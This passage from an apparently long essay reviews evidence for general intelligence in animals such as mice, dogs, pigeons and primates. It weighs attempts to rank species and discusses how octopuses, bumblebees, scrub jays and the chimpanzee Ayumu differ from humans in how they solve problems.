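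The mouse result has replicated well within one laboratory. In two further groups of 30 mice, the general factor accounted for 41 to 42% of the variance, and a study of 241 mice found a narrower spatial factor beneath the general one, much as in human test batteries. Results from other laboratories are more mixed. One found a general factor that accounted for about 30% of the variance, but in another's battery the tasks did not all load in the same direction.

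Matzel, Wass and Kolata (2011), in *Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*, report a test of whether quick learners were just fitter or less frightened, which compared mice's learning scores with 31 measures of fitness, senses, movement and fear. Balance, running speed, sensitivity to pain and the usual signs of fear had no consistent relation to learning. Exploration was related to learning, with better learners venturing sooner onto the exposed arms of a raised maze.

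Two experiments then tested whether boldness makes mice learn faster. In one, an anti-anxiety drug made the mice explore more. In the other, 12 days of exposure to unfamiliar places had the same effect, which lasted at least a month. Neither treatment improved their learning. Matzel and colleagues think faster learning leads to more exploration, because a fast learner gets used to the safe part of a maze sooner and so moves on to the exposed part sooner. Something else, such as alertness, could still affect both exploring and learning. But these experiments changed a suspected cause and checked whether the scores changed too, which few studies of the human general factor have done.

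### Monkeys, dogs and pigeons

Banerjee and colleagues gave 22 tamarins 11 tasks and estimated loadings of between 0.25 and 0.54 on a general factor. The squares of these loadings average 13%, against 38% for the 42 human tests in the study by Johnson and colleagues. All the loadings were positive, but the statistical model didn't allow negative ones, so this is weak evidence for a general factor. Better evidence is that a single ranking of the monkeys correctly predicted which of two would do better on a given task for 64.5% of the pairs. Only 2.4% of 10,000 simulations with random scores exceeded that figure. Tamarins therefore probably have a general factor, though a weak one. The researchers found no group factors, but they suspect that noisy measurements may have hidden them.

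The result for dogs is stronger. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, gave 129 pet dogs seven tasks. The final analysis used five of the tasks: getting treats out of a wobbling toy, finding the opening in a box, remembering which pot held food, working out that new behaviour earned a reward, and learning to hold eye contact. A general factor accounted for 30% of the variance in scores. The first principal component of the same scores would account for about 43%, somewhat more than in the first mouse study.

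Old dogs tend to do worse at many tasks, which alone could make the scores correlate, but removing the effect of age only lowered the figure to 28%. The five tasks also formed two group factors, problem solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. When 59 of the dogs later learned which side of a room had food, those with higher general scores tended to need fewer trials (a correlation of −0.42).

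However, the factor excludes two tasks, following a pointing finger and paying attention to odd events, and the second had little connection with the rest. Leaving out tasks that don't fit makes the factor look stronger. All five remaining tasks rewarded the dogs with treats. Dogs with high scores were also more active, more interested in new toys and better trained, so the factor may partly reflect eagerness and training.

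The case for pigeons is weaker. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 birds on touchscreen tasks that involved matching pictures, remembering a colour for a few seconds, switching when the rewarded colour changed, and pecking a target quickly. The tests took each bird 84 days on average. With all the tasks included, two components accounted for 36% and 32% of the variance. When the researchers left out reaction time, all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for 44 or 45% of the variance, and they called it similar to g.

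However, two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and picture matching had a loading of 0.25 or less. Most of the correlations were based on 16 to 18 birds. With so few, unrelated tasks would quite often correlate at 0.2 or more by chance, and Flaim and Blaisdell themselves call the analysis underpowered. Older pigeons had also done more experiments (age and experience correlated at 0.83), so nobody can separate their effects.

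*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found no significant correlations between tasks, and the first component accounted for only 20.4% of the variance. The study mentions a rule of thumb that a species has a general factor if all tasks load positively on the first component and that component accounts for more than 30% of the variance. This is a poor rule, because with only three tasks the first component would pass 30% even if the tasks were uncorrelated.

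### What an average of 0.185 means

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided the problem of percentages by using the correlations between pairs of tasks. They collected 555 correlations, which averaged 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). The correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species. Poirier and colleagues conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

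This result is largely consistent with the mouse studies. Five tasks that all correlate at 0.185 have a first component that explains 35% of the variance, close to the 38% that Matzel and colleagues found. The findings seem to disagree because one is reported as a percentage of variance, which seems similar to human results, and the other as a correlation, which seems negligible. The interval excludes zero, so animals do show a slight positive manifold on average, but it also excludes the human average of 0.45 to 0.50.

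### Why poor tests can hide a real factor

Animals' scores may correlate weakly because the tests are bad. A test's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between individuals and not luck. If the errors in two tests are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.25. Spearman used the same formula in reverse to calculate his correlation of 1.01, which is an impossible value.

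Few researchers had checked the reliability of the usual tests for apes, so Bohn and colleagues gave 43 great apes at Leipzig Zoo a set of five tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Four tasks tested whether an ape followed a person's gaze to the ceiling, chose a cup that rattled when shaken, inferred from a silent cup that the food was in the other one, and picked seven pieces of food over five. The fifth, used in the second half of the study, tested whether an ape would wait 20 seconds for two pellets instead of taking one at once. It replaced a test of switching between rules, which had given no meaningful results.

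Most of the tasks had a reliability of about 0.75, but the task of choosing the larger amount of food had a reliability of only about 0.5. The apes as a group chose the larger amount more often than chance every time, which is good evidence that apes can do this. But the task was a poor measure of which apes were better at it.

Bohn and colleagues tested 43 apes from four species. With measurement error removed, more than 75% of the remaining differences between apes were stable over time. In the first half of the study, the only substantial correlation between abilities was between judging amounts and inferring from one cup's silence that the food was in the other. That correlation reappeared in the second half, along with four others. Gaze following was largely unrelated to the other abilities, and it was also the only task in which the right response never earned food. Bohn and colleagues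 accept that stable differences in motivation or attentiveness could explain the correlations. Pooling species with different averages can also create or hide correlations, so the study isn't clear evidence about differences within one species.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues had earlier compared more than 100 chimpanzees and orangutans with young children on tasks about space, number and social understanding. According to Bohn and colleagues, only the children's scores had a separate social factor. Apes' narrower abilities may therefore be organised differently from ours, even if apes have a general factor.

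Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, tested the executive functions that process overlap theory treats as a bottleneck. They gave 55 chimpanzees and 185 children aged three to six nine tasks, three each for working memory, shifting attention and holding back an impulse. In the impulse tasks, food was visible in a transparent container that wouldn't open, and the right choice was an opaque one. Tasks meant to measure the same function did not form a separate factor. After the researchers dropped the tasks least suited to the analysis, a common factor accounted for 19% of the variance in chimpanzees, and the impulse tasks didn't fit with the rest.

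This is only weak evidence against a general ability in chimpanzees, because the common factor accounted for even less of the variance in the children, 16%, and humans are the one species whose positive manifold nobody disputes. Most of the children's correlations were at least positive, though, unlike the chimpanzees'. The low figures may be due largely to the tasks, which the researchers had deliberately made as different as possible and some of which were only moderately reliable.

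### How small samples exaggerate

Although low reliability makes correlations look smaller than they are, small samples can inflate the published ones. Suppose two tasks really correlate at 0.185, the average in the meta-analysis, and a researcher tests 22 animals. The measured correlation would have to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant. That will happen roughly one time in eight, and the reported figure will then be more than twice the true one. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these exaggerated figures. The researcher would need about 230 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting the true correlation.

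Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues, in *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, estimated how common this is, using 28 published meta-analyses of animal learning, memory and decision-making. The average study had a 17% chance of detecting the effect it tested for, or 9% after a correction for unpublished results. Significant findings overstated the true effect by a factor of 2.9 before the correction and 7.8 after it, and with the correction about one in ten were in the wrong direction. Most of these studies didn't test for a general factor, so the exact figures may not apply to those that did. But small samples, such as groups of 22 tamarins or 22 pigeons, cause this problem.

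Whether a general factor appears in pheasants can depend on which tasks are used. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports tests of 31 birds on nine tasks, with separate analyses of all 84 possible sets of six tasks. A significant single factor appeared in 14 of the sets and usually accounted for 28 to 35% of the variance, similar to published results for other species. Only one of the 84 sets met the general requirements for factor analysis. A laboratory that used only one of the 14 sets could have reported a general factor in pheasants.

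### General ability or associative learning?

Most tasks used to test animals require the animal to learn that some cue or action goes with a reward, which psychologists call associative learning. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, points out that differences in this one mechanism could produce a general factor without any general ability.

van Horik, Langley and colleagues examined the idea in up to 187 pheasants, using four tasks in which one of two colours earned a reward and the rewarded colour later switched. They found a strong positive correlation between how quickly a bird learned the first rule and how quickly it learned the reversed one. That is what you would expect if both stages depend on associative learning, but a factor built from such tasks would tell us little about, say, spatial memory.

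The distinction matters because simple associative learning seems to have little to do with human intelligence. Flaim and Blaisdell cite an early study in which how quickly children learned which picture came with a reward was unrelated to their IQ scores. Performance on harder versions, such as learning which of several words go together, correlates with g. The simple task may be more demanding for an animal that has never seen anything like it, in which case it would be a better test for pigeons than for children.

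It's also doubtful whether associative learning is a single ability. Troisi (2021) cites many studies in which animals' scores on different tests of the same ability showed little consistency, especially in associative learning. If an animal can be good at one kind of association and bad at another, associative learning can't easily explain correlations across a whole battery of tests.

The best evidence for an ability wider than learning again comes from mice. Sauce and Matzel describe two reasoning tests that mice took besides the usual five learning tasks. One was a branching maze with food at several end points, where a mouse that searched systematically wasted fewer steps. The researchers scored the mice only after they had stopped improving, so that learning speed wouldn't affect the scores. The scores correlated at 0.60 with general learning ability, though remembering which branches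 were already empty must also have helped the mice do well in the maze.

The second test made almost no demands on short-term memory. The mice first learned that seeing one object meant there was food under another. Then they saw a new object, followed by a set of familiar objects and another new one. A mouse that reasons by exclusion should look under the second new object. Success correlated at 0.44 with general learning ability. However, a mouse that likes new things would also go to that object, and in this laboratory the good learners explored more.

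### What would count as a general ability

To show that a general ability causes the general factor in a species, researchers would need tasks that use different senses, movements and rewards, and would have to repeat each task enough to show that it is reliable. Scores would have to remain correlated after controlling for age, experience, appetite and boldness, and they would have to predict success at problems that animals can't solve by association alone. Even then, the correlations might come from harmful mutations, as Arden and Zietsch suggest. The most direct test is to change one suspected cause and see whether performance improves on all the tasks.

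Mice come closest to showing a general ability. The mouse studies have the largest samples and use varied rewards, and boosting exploration did not boost learning. Researchers at Rutgers University, where Matzel works, also found that training the working memory of mice raised their overall scores on the learning battery, but by less when the training demanded less attention. This is some evidence of a real shared cause, possibly attention, which the human data of Burgoyne and colleagues also supported. But most of the mouse evidence comes from one laboratory and one strain, and the wild striped mice showed nothing similar.

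Dogs provide the second-strongest evidence for a general ability, and it would be much stronger if some of the tasks in a test battery didn't use food as a reward. The question is still open for apes, partly because there are so few to test. Leipzig Zoo had 24 chimpanzees, about a tenth of the number needed to detect a correlation between tasks as small as the average in animals.

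## Can species be ranked on a single scale of intelligence?

The idea that animals stand on a ladder with humans at the top, later called the *scala naturae* (ladder of nature), goes back to Aristotle. Some psychologists were still using it in the 1960s. M. E. Bitterman, for example, gave learning problems to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, classed each performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike", and described what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

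William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 that species do not form an ascending scale. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, recounts their argument and largely accepts it. Evolution branches like a tree, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. Rats did not descend from goldfish, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor. Comparing a fish, a turtle, a rat and a monkey therefore doesn't retrace the steps by which intelligence evolved.

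This rules out the ladder as an account of evolutionary history, but species could still be ranked by intelligence. Body weight also evolved along many branches, and animals can still be ranked by weight. Macphail allows that if one species could solve a wider range of problems than another, it would be reasonable to call it more intelligent, even if the two had evolved along quite different paths. Gary Greenberg goes further in a reply to Hodos and Campbell and defends a modified ladder, on which evolution leads to higher levels of complexity. Ranking species by test scores doesn't require that assumption, but the tests must be fair to every species.

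### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail doubted that any such test had yet shown a difference. After surveying experiments on learning in vertebrates, he proposed that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent, and that humans are more intelligent because we have an inborn capacity for language. He called this a null hypothesis, meaning an assumption to keep until evidence overturns it. When one species solves a problem and another fails, the second may simply be less hungry, see less well or lack hands. Macphail, following Bitterman, called these contextual variables.

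His main example concerns disappointment. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed abruptly when the reward dropped to 16, and became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms didn't slow down when the reward dropped to four. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish do not. But he later found that goldfish can learn to associate a colour with the direction of a line, and Macphail argues that an animal able to link two such stimuli should also be able to form expectations. Rats also don't always react as they did to the pellets. When experimenters switched rats in a runway to a weaker sugar solution, they did not become slower than rats that had always had the weaker one.

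Differences in temperament can also be mistaken for differences in intelligence. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested 60 rhesus macaques and 40 Barbary macaques. The rhesus macaques were more willing to approach an unfamiliar toy, but the two species did about equally well on each of three tests of social understanding. Those tests recorded only where the monkeys looked and for how long. If the monkeys had needed to handle an unfamiliar device, the rhesus macaques might have seemed more intelligent because they were bolder.

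Nobody can make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat. Bitterman proposed repeating the experiment at many levels of hunger and, if the fish failed at all of them, ruling out hunger as the explanation. Researchers would have to do the same for eyesight, type of reward and everything else that might matter, so they have rarely tried. A supporter of the null hypothesis can also always suggest another unchecked variable.

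Success on a task is also weak evidence that one species is more intelligent than another. Chimpanzees can stand on a box to reach a banana, but trained pigeons have solved a version of the same problem. Macphail's hypothesis is therefore better as a rule about the burden of proof than as a description of animals. One way to challenge it is to compare species on many different tasks. Poor eyesight or clumsy hands should hurt a species on some tasks and not on others, so if the same species consistently do better, contextual variables such as these become a less likely explanation.

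### Rankings from published experiments and sightings

In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on captive primates from 24 genera (groups of closely related species). The nine kinds of experiment included reaching around a barrier, pulling the right string, using a tool and picking the odd object out. The researchers ranked the genera on each kind and looked for one order that would fit all the rankings. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes ranked above all other genera. Some summaries give the 85% as a share of variance, which is a different measure.

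The experiments came from different laboratories, which often used different methods for different species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, note that many studies compared highly trained apes with monkeys that were new to testing. The choice of tasks also matters. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, point out that Deaner's set included tool use, at which great apes excel, but hardly any tests of impulse control.

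Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used published reports of primate behavior rather than test scores. They counted cases of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as insects inside wood) in 62 species. One factor explained 65% of the variance in these five measures, which implies an average correlation between them of up to about 0.56. The resulting ranking of species agreed with Deaner's and correlated with brain size.

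Biologists watch chimpanzees far more than most other primates, so they have more chances to see and report innovations in chimpanzees. Reader and colleagues corrected the counts of reported innovations for the amount of research on each species. Correcting for what observers think is worth reporting is harder, since they may see an odd action as deception in an ape but as an accident in a lemur. Opportunity also matters, because members of the same species use tools much more in captivity than in the wild.

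A few species can also produce most of a correlation. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three genera, the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys, account for 96% of the recorded cases of primate tool use. Suppose that among 59 species two measures are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, and that three other species average 4 points higher on both. Across all 62 species, the measures will correlate at 0.42. These results would be good evidence that the three species are ahead, but no evidence that the other 59 can be ranked.

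### Self-control and brain size

Evan MacLean and colleagues avoided some of these problems in 2014 by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, much like the tamarins' task, the animal had to follow food to a new hiding place instead of going back to the old one. In the other, it learned to reach into the open end of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing straight at the food. A species' absolute brain size best predicted its success, while the size of its social groups predicted little.

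Burkart and colleagues compared these self-control scores with Deaner's ranking, which came from separate data. The scores accounted for about 66% of the differences in Deaner's general factor, although the comparison had only 11 data points. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that primates can be roughly ranked.

The order may not extend to other animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* re-analysed the results of the task with the moving food and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, though some of the other groups contained only a few species. The task can't rank groups that do no better than chance. MacLean's original analysis had found the link with brain size in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals.

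MacLean's sample also included very few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* covered more of them and found that they did as well as great apes, despite having much smaller brains. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* found that guppies matched many mammals and birds, even though a guppy's brain is less than a hundredth the size of the smallest brain in MacLean's study.

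The tasks may be too easy to reveal much about intelligence. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes stopping a useless movement, as in the cylinder task, from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which is harder. Amici and colleagues add that transparent plastic confuses several species, so an animal may bump into the cylinder because it doesn't understand the material. If so, the guppies' success casts at least as much doubt on the task as a measure of intelligence as on the importance of brain size.

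### The same battery for apes, children and monkeys

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following food hidden under moving cups, comparing amounts or choosing a tool that works. Six were social, such as copying a solution, understanding pointing or working out someone's goal. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. If the children had simply had more general ability, they should have done better on both.

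The result depends on the children's age, since older children would have beaten the chimpanzees at the physical tasks too. The social tasks also favoured the children, because a human always did the pointing, looking and demonstrating. Herrmann's results show that human and ape abilities don't develop in parallel, but they are weak evidence about how much the species differ in social intelligence generally.

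Schmitt and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons, and found that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the great apes. Chimpanzees did better than macaques at spatial tasks and tool use, but at none of the social tasks. However, a comparison of 13 macaques with 106 chimpanzees has an 80% chance of detecting only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so smaller advantages for the apes could easily have gone unnoticed. Schmitt and colleagues also warn that a battery designed around human skills may underestimate both what other primates can do and how much they differ.

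Amici and colleagues looked directly for a single scale. They analysed results from 17 tasks taken by 99 animals from seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques. The tasks covered impulse control, memory, following hidden food as it moved, and choosing the cloth or string that would pull food closer. Their model treated each score as the sum of three parts: the species' general level, its strength or weakness in that kind of task, and error. General level accounted for 17% of the variance, strengths and weaknesses in particular kinds of task for 17%, and error for 66%.

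About half of the consistent differences between species fitted a single scale. Spider monkeys were the best at choosing the right cloth or string, and orangutans were the best at controlling impulses. The great apes did not beat the monkeys overall. Different people had tested different species, which could have created false strengths and weaknesses. When the researchers kept only the three monkey species, all tested by one person, particular strengths still accounted for 13%.

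The contrast with Deaner's 85% is smaller than it looks, because the share of differences that a single scale covers depends on which species are compared. Suppose species' general levels and their particular strengths each have a variance of 1. A single scale then covers half of the differences. If adding lemurs and other species with much lower general levels raises the first variance to 5, the scale covers five sixths, or 83%, although no species has become less specialised. Deaner's 24 genera ranged from lemurs to apes, while most of Amici's seven species were near the top of Deaner's ranking. Amici and colleagues doubt that this explains the disagreement and attribute it more to the choice of tasks. Both could contribute, and in either case a single scale will be more useful for comparing an ape with a lemur than for comparing two apes. For example, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010),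 in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, found bonobos better at understanding others and chimpanzees better with tools, so ranking the two species requires choosing how much each skill counts.

### General ability alongside special skills

Burkart and colleagues think that animal minds combine a general ability with specialised skills. Some skills are clearly domain-specific. Birds that store food, for example, can have an excellent memory for places without being unusually good at anything else. A digging wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its young has to start the whole sequence again, so its apparent planning is a fixed routine.

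Burkart and colleagues argue that specialised skills alone can't explain why the same primates do well at so many tasks. If minds consisted only of such skills, each species would have the ones its way of life required, and none would do better than the others in general. Specialised skills also need little brain tissue, so we wouldn't expect the general factor across species to correlate with brain size.

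Amici and colleagues offer another explanation, that separate skills can evolve together. Living in large groups might favour both better coordination and better reasoning about relationships, and a species under that pressure would score well on both even without a general ability. The argument from brain size partly answers this, but the evidence from crows and guppies weakens it outside the primates.

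Burkart and colleagues also warn against treating every quick, effortless skill as inborn. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. The first group learned the skill and practised it until it became automatic. A general ability can therefore produce an uneven set of skills, because different animals use it to learn different things. A species' score for tool use may also depend on which population researchers tested.

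### Why a factor within a species says nothing about species

Burkart and colleagues cite evidence from differences within species, such as mice, and between primate species. Arden and Zietsch warn that the two kinds of difference can be unrelated, and simple arithmetic supports them. If you add ten points to every chimpanzee's memory score, the chimpanzee average rises by ten, but the correlation among chimpanzees between memory and any other test stays the same. By adding or subtracting points in this way, you could make the species rank in the same order on every test, or in no consistent order, without changing any correlation within a species.

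Such reversals also occur in nature. Large mammal species generally live longer than small ones, but large dogs die younger than small dogs.

A general factor within a species can also have different causes from one across species. Harmful mutations could produce a general factor among mice, but most of their effect will average out when researchers compare mice with rats. If members of each species had about the same number of brain cells but species differed greatly, there might be a general factor across species and perhaps none within them. The results of Amici and colleagues look somewhat like this, since consistent differences between individuals of the same species explained less than 4% of the variance. Burkart and colleagues would attribute most such cases to small samples, and they may be right, but it is mathematically possible to have a general factor at one level and not the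 other.

*Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* reports that dogs' scores on different tests of self-control are not correlated, which is a reason not to call one dog more self-controlled than another based on a single task. This doesn't refute MacLean's ranking of species, because individual dogs' scores could be uncorrelated across tasks even if dogs, on average, did better or worse than wolves on every task. For the same reason, even if a general factor were conclusively established in mice, we could not infer from it whether mice are more intelligent than goldfish.

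## How unlike human intelligence is the intelligence of other animals?

Ethologists study behaviour in the conditions for which it evolved, so they start from how an animal lives rather than from one test for every species. Jakob von Uexküll, a Baltic German biologist who influenced them, argued in the early twentieth century that each species lives in its own world, or *Umwelt*, made up of what it can sense and act on. In his best-known example, a female tick waits on a plant until she smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin. She then lets go, and if she lands on something warm, she looks for a bare patch and starts to feed. She responds to a dog and a deer in much the same way, and the colours of flowers are not part of her *Umwelt*.

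An animal's intelligence can differ from ours in the problems it solves, how well it solves them, or the mechanism it uses. A difference in mechanism is the hardest to establish, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

### What an octopus's arms do without its brain

An octopus has more than 500 million neurons, about 350 million of them in its arms, according to Sivitilli, Smith and Gire (2022), in *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*. Each arm has 200 to 300 suckers, and a cluster of neurons at the base of each sucker uses what the sucker senses to control it and the muscles nearby. The arms have no joints and can bend anywhere, so planning every bend in the brain would take an impossible amount of calculation. Sivitilli and colleagues propose that the brain instead sends simple commands and the arms work out the details from what they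 touch.

A detached octopus arm still moves when researchers stimulate it. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* reports that the number of nerve signals in the first tenth of a second helped predict which movement would follow. The octopus's brain seems to lack a point-for-point map of the body. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes experiments in which stimulating the brain's highest motor centres caused several arms to make the same movement, and researchers could not make any one arm move separately.

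Maze experiments have shown that an octopus's brain can still direct a single arm. In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (2011), octopuses learned to reach with one arm into whichever of three compartments carried a visual mark. In *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020) then used mazes with two branches in which the octopus had to rely on touch or on sensing its arm's position. Both branches held food, but a net blocked the wrong one, according to *Right or left* (2020) from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology.

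Octopuses that had learned either kind of maze could also solve it with arms they hadn't used before. According to OIST's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, the researchers concluded that the learning happens in the brain. That is likely, but a ring of nerves connects the arms without going through the brain, so information could in principle pass between them that way. The maze with the visual mark is better evidence that the brain controls the arm, since the octopus had to use its eyes to guide it.

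The behavior of octopus arms can be explained by a nerve cord in each arm that works like a spinal cord, a comparison that *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* also makes. This explanation is simpler than the idea, which people sometimes express, that the arms have minds of their own. Your spinal cord starts pulling your hand off a hot stove before you feel any pain, and we don't call that a decision. Octopus arms do far more than this. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* suggests that when octopuses searched inside a dome for a hidden object, their sweeping movements may have needed little or no control from the brain. But none of these experiments shows an arm learning something or choosing a goal by itself.

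The octopus therefore differs from us mainly in mechanism, because an unusually large share of its movement is controlled outside the brain. Choosing the right branch of a maze is an ordinary problem, and the octopuses weren't unusually good at it.

### Bumblebees that learn what they didn't discover

For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box that a bee could open only in two steps. The bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, without a reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid and uncover sugar solution. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box, and only one blue tab was ever moved out of the way.

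Training bees to do it was hard too. They would push the red tab for sugar but ignored the blue one, so the researchers put extra sugar under the blue tab and gradually removed it. This took about two days per bee. The researchers then let each of 15 untrained bees forage alongside a trained one for up to 13.3 hours. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never been rewarded for the first step. The researchers counted how many boxes three of the five later opened on their own, and two of those three opened ten or more.

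Many researchers think that only humans can learn from others what they could not have discovered alone. The bees are evidence against this. Three colonies' failure doesn't prove that no bumblebee could ever solve the box alone, but it seems unlikely that one would. Bumblebees in one study spent an average of about eight days as foragers, so 24 days is longer than most would have. Bumblebees can discover simpler solutions themselves. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), 13 bees in two colonies learned to solve a one-step box without a demonstrator.

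The bees may have learned the two steps without copying anyone. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew around, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs and pushed through in a single movement. Ten of the 15 learners had been with a demonstrator that squeezed through, including all five that succeeded. If the technique made no difference, this would happen about 8% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

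Learners often followed the demonstrator so closely that their antennae touched it, and a bee that follows a squeezer this closely ends up squeezing too. It makes the right movement and soon finds sugar, which is enough for associative learning. Bridges and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, had already given a similar explanation of how bumblebees learn from each other to pull a string for food.

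If that is right, the bees, like us, can learn a skill from others that they would probably not have found alone. The mechanism differs, since you can tell a person why the blue tab has to move first. People also keep improving what they learn from one another, which is how human techniques become complex, whereas here the experimenters invented the solution and taught it to the first bees. Wild bumblebees would have little chance to build on a discovery, because in temperate regions a colony usually dies out within a year and only young queens survive.

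### Jays that remember what they hid, where and when

Scrub jays, members of the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide one of these foods in one side of a sand-filled tray and, five days later, the other food in the other side. The birds got the tray back four hours after that, when the worms had been buried for either four hours or 124 hours, depending on which food the jay had hidden first. Before the final tests the researchers took out all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds couldn't rely on sight or smell.

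Four hours after hiding the food, 80% of the jays that had learned that worms rot searched first where they had hidden worms. After 124 hours, all of them searched first where they had hidden peanuts. They seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

Forgetting where the worms were doesn't explain the jays' choice, because another group still searched the worm side first after 124 hours. That group had only ever found fresh worms, since the researchers secretly replaced the old ones. If the memory of the worms faded, it should have faded in both groups. *Time in mind* describes a later experiment that also ruled out the possibility that the jays were going by how familiar a tray seemed.

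Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, repeated the test with four trays, two of which the birds couldn't use for hiding food. Only four of their 11 jays finished. After four hours, all four searched the worm tray first. After 76 hours, one went first to the nut tray, one to the worm tray and two to trays where they had hidden nothing, which is no better than guessing. Searches overall shifted from worms towards nuts, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Worsfold and colleagues say that their data add confidence in the earlier findings. That seems too strong a claim to base on four birds, and the jays that only ever found fresh worms are still better evidence against the idea of fading memory.

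A harder objection is that a jay could know that its worms have gone bad without remembering the day it hid them. Psychologists call the memory of a particular past experience episodic memory. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that he knows what was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 but doesn't remember the signing. He thinks a better test is to ask an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise.

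In one such test, pigeons first learned to peck a red light if they had just received food and a green light if they hadn't. They then learned a separate task, in which pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. When the red and green lights unexpectedly appeared after this task, the pigeons chose correctly 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They chose correctly over 80% of the time when the lines had brought the opposite of what they expected. This is good evidence that pigeons can report something they were never trained to remember in that situation. But the lights came on immediately, so we can't tell from this result whether a jay can recall an afternoon five days earlier.

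The jays differ from us most clearly in the problem they solve. Few people need to remember where they buried many small, perishable pieces of food, as the jays do. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which mountain chickadees, which also store food, were more likely to survive the winter if they had better spatial memory.

Birds and humans share at least part of the mechanism of memory. Birds' memory for hidden food depends on the hippocampus, as human episodic memory does, according to *Why might animals remember?* Behavioural tests cannot show whether a jay also relives the moment when it hid the food.

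### Ayumu and the numerals

In 2007 a young chimpanzee called Ayumu appeared to beat university students at a memory test, described in Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. The researchers had taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then showed Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine students five numerals for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before covering them with white squares. Each participant had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A random guess would be right once in 120 tries.

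The students and Ai got worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu hardly did. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move your eyes around the screen, he was right about 79% of the time, and none of the students came close. Ai did worse than the average student, so not all chimpanzees are better than people at this task. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's ability with the unusually detailed visual memory that some children have and usually lose as they grow up.

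But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and each student had only one session of 50 trials. After practice, two people matched Ayumu's accuracy in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009). Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on five numerals shown for 650 milliseconds. After 15,000 trials, which would take 15 weeks at their usual pace, the students scored 100% and 98%. The training also improved their performance at 210 milliseconds, although they had hardly practised at that duration.

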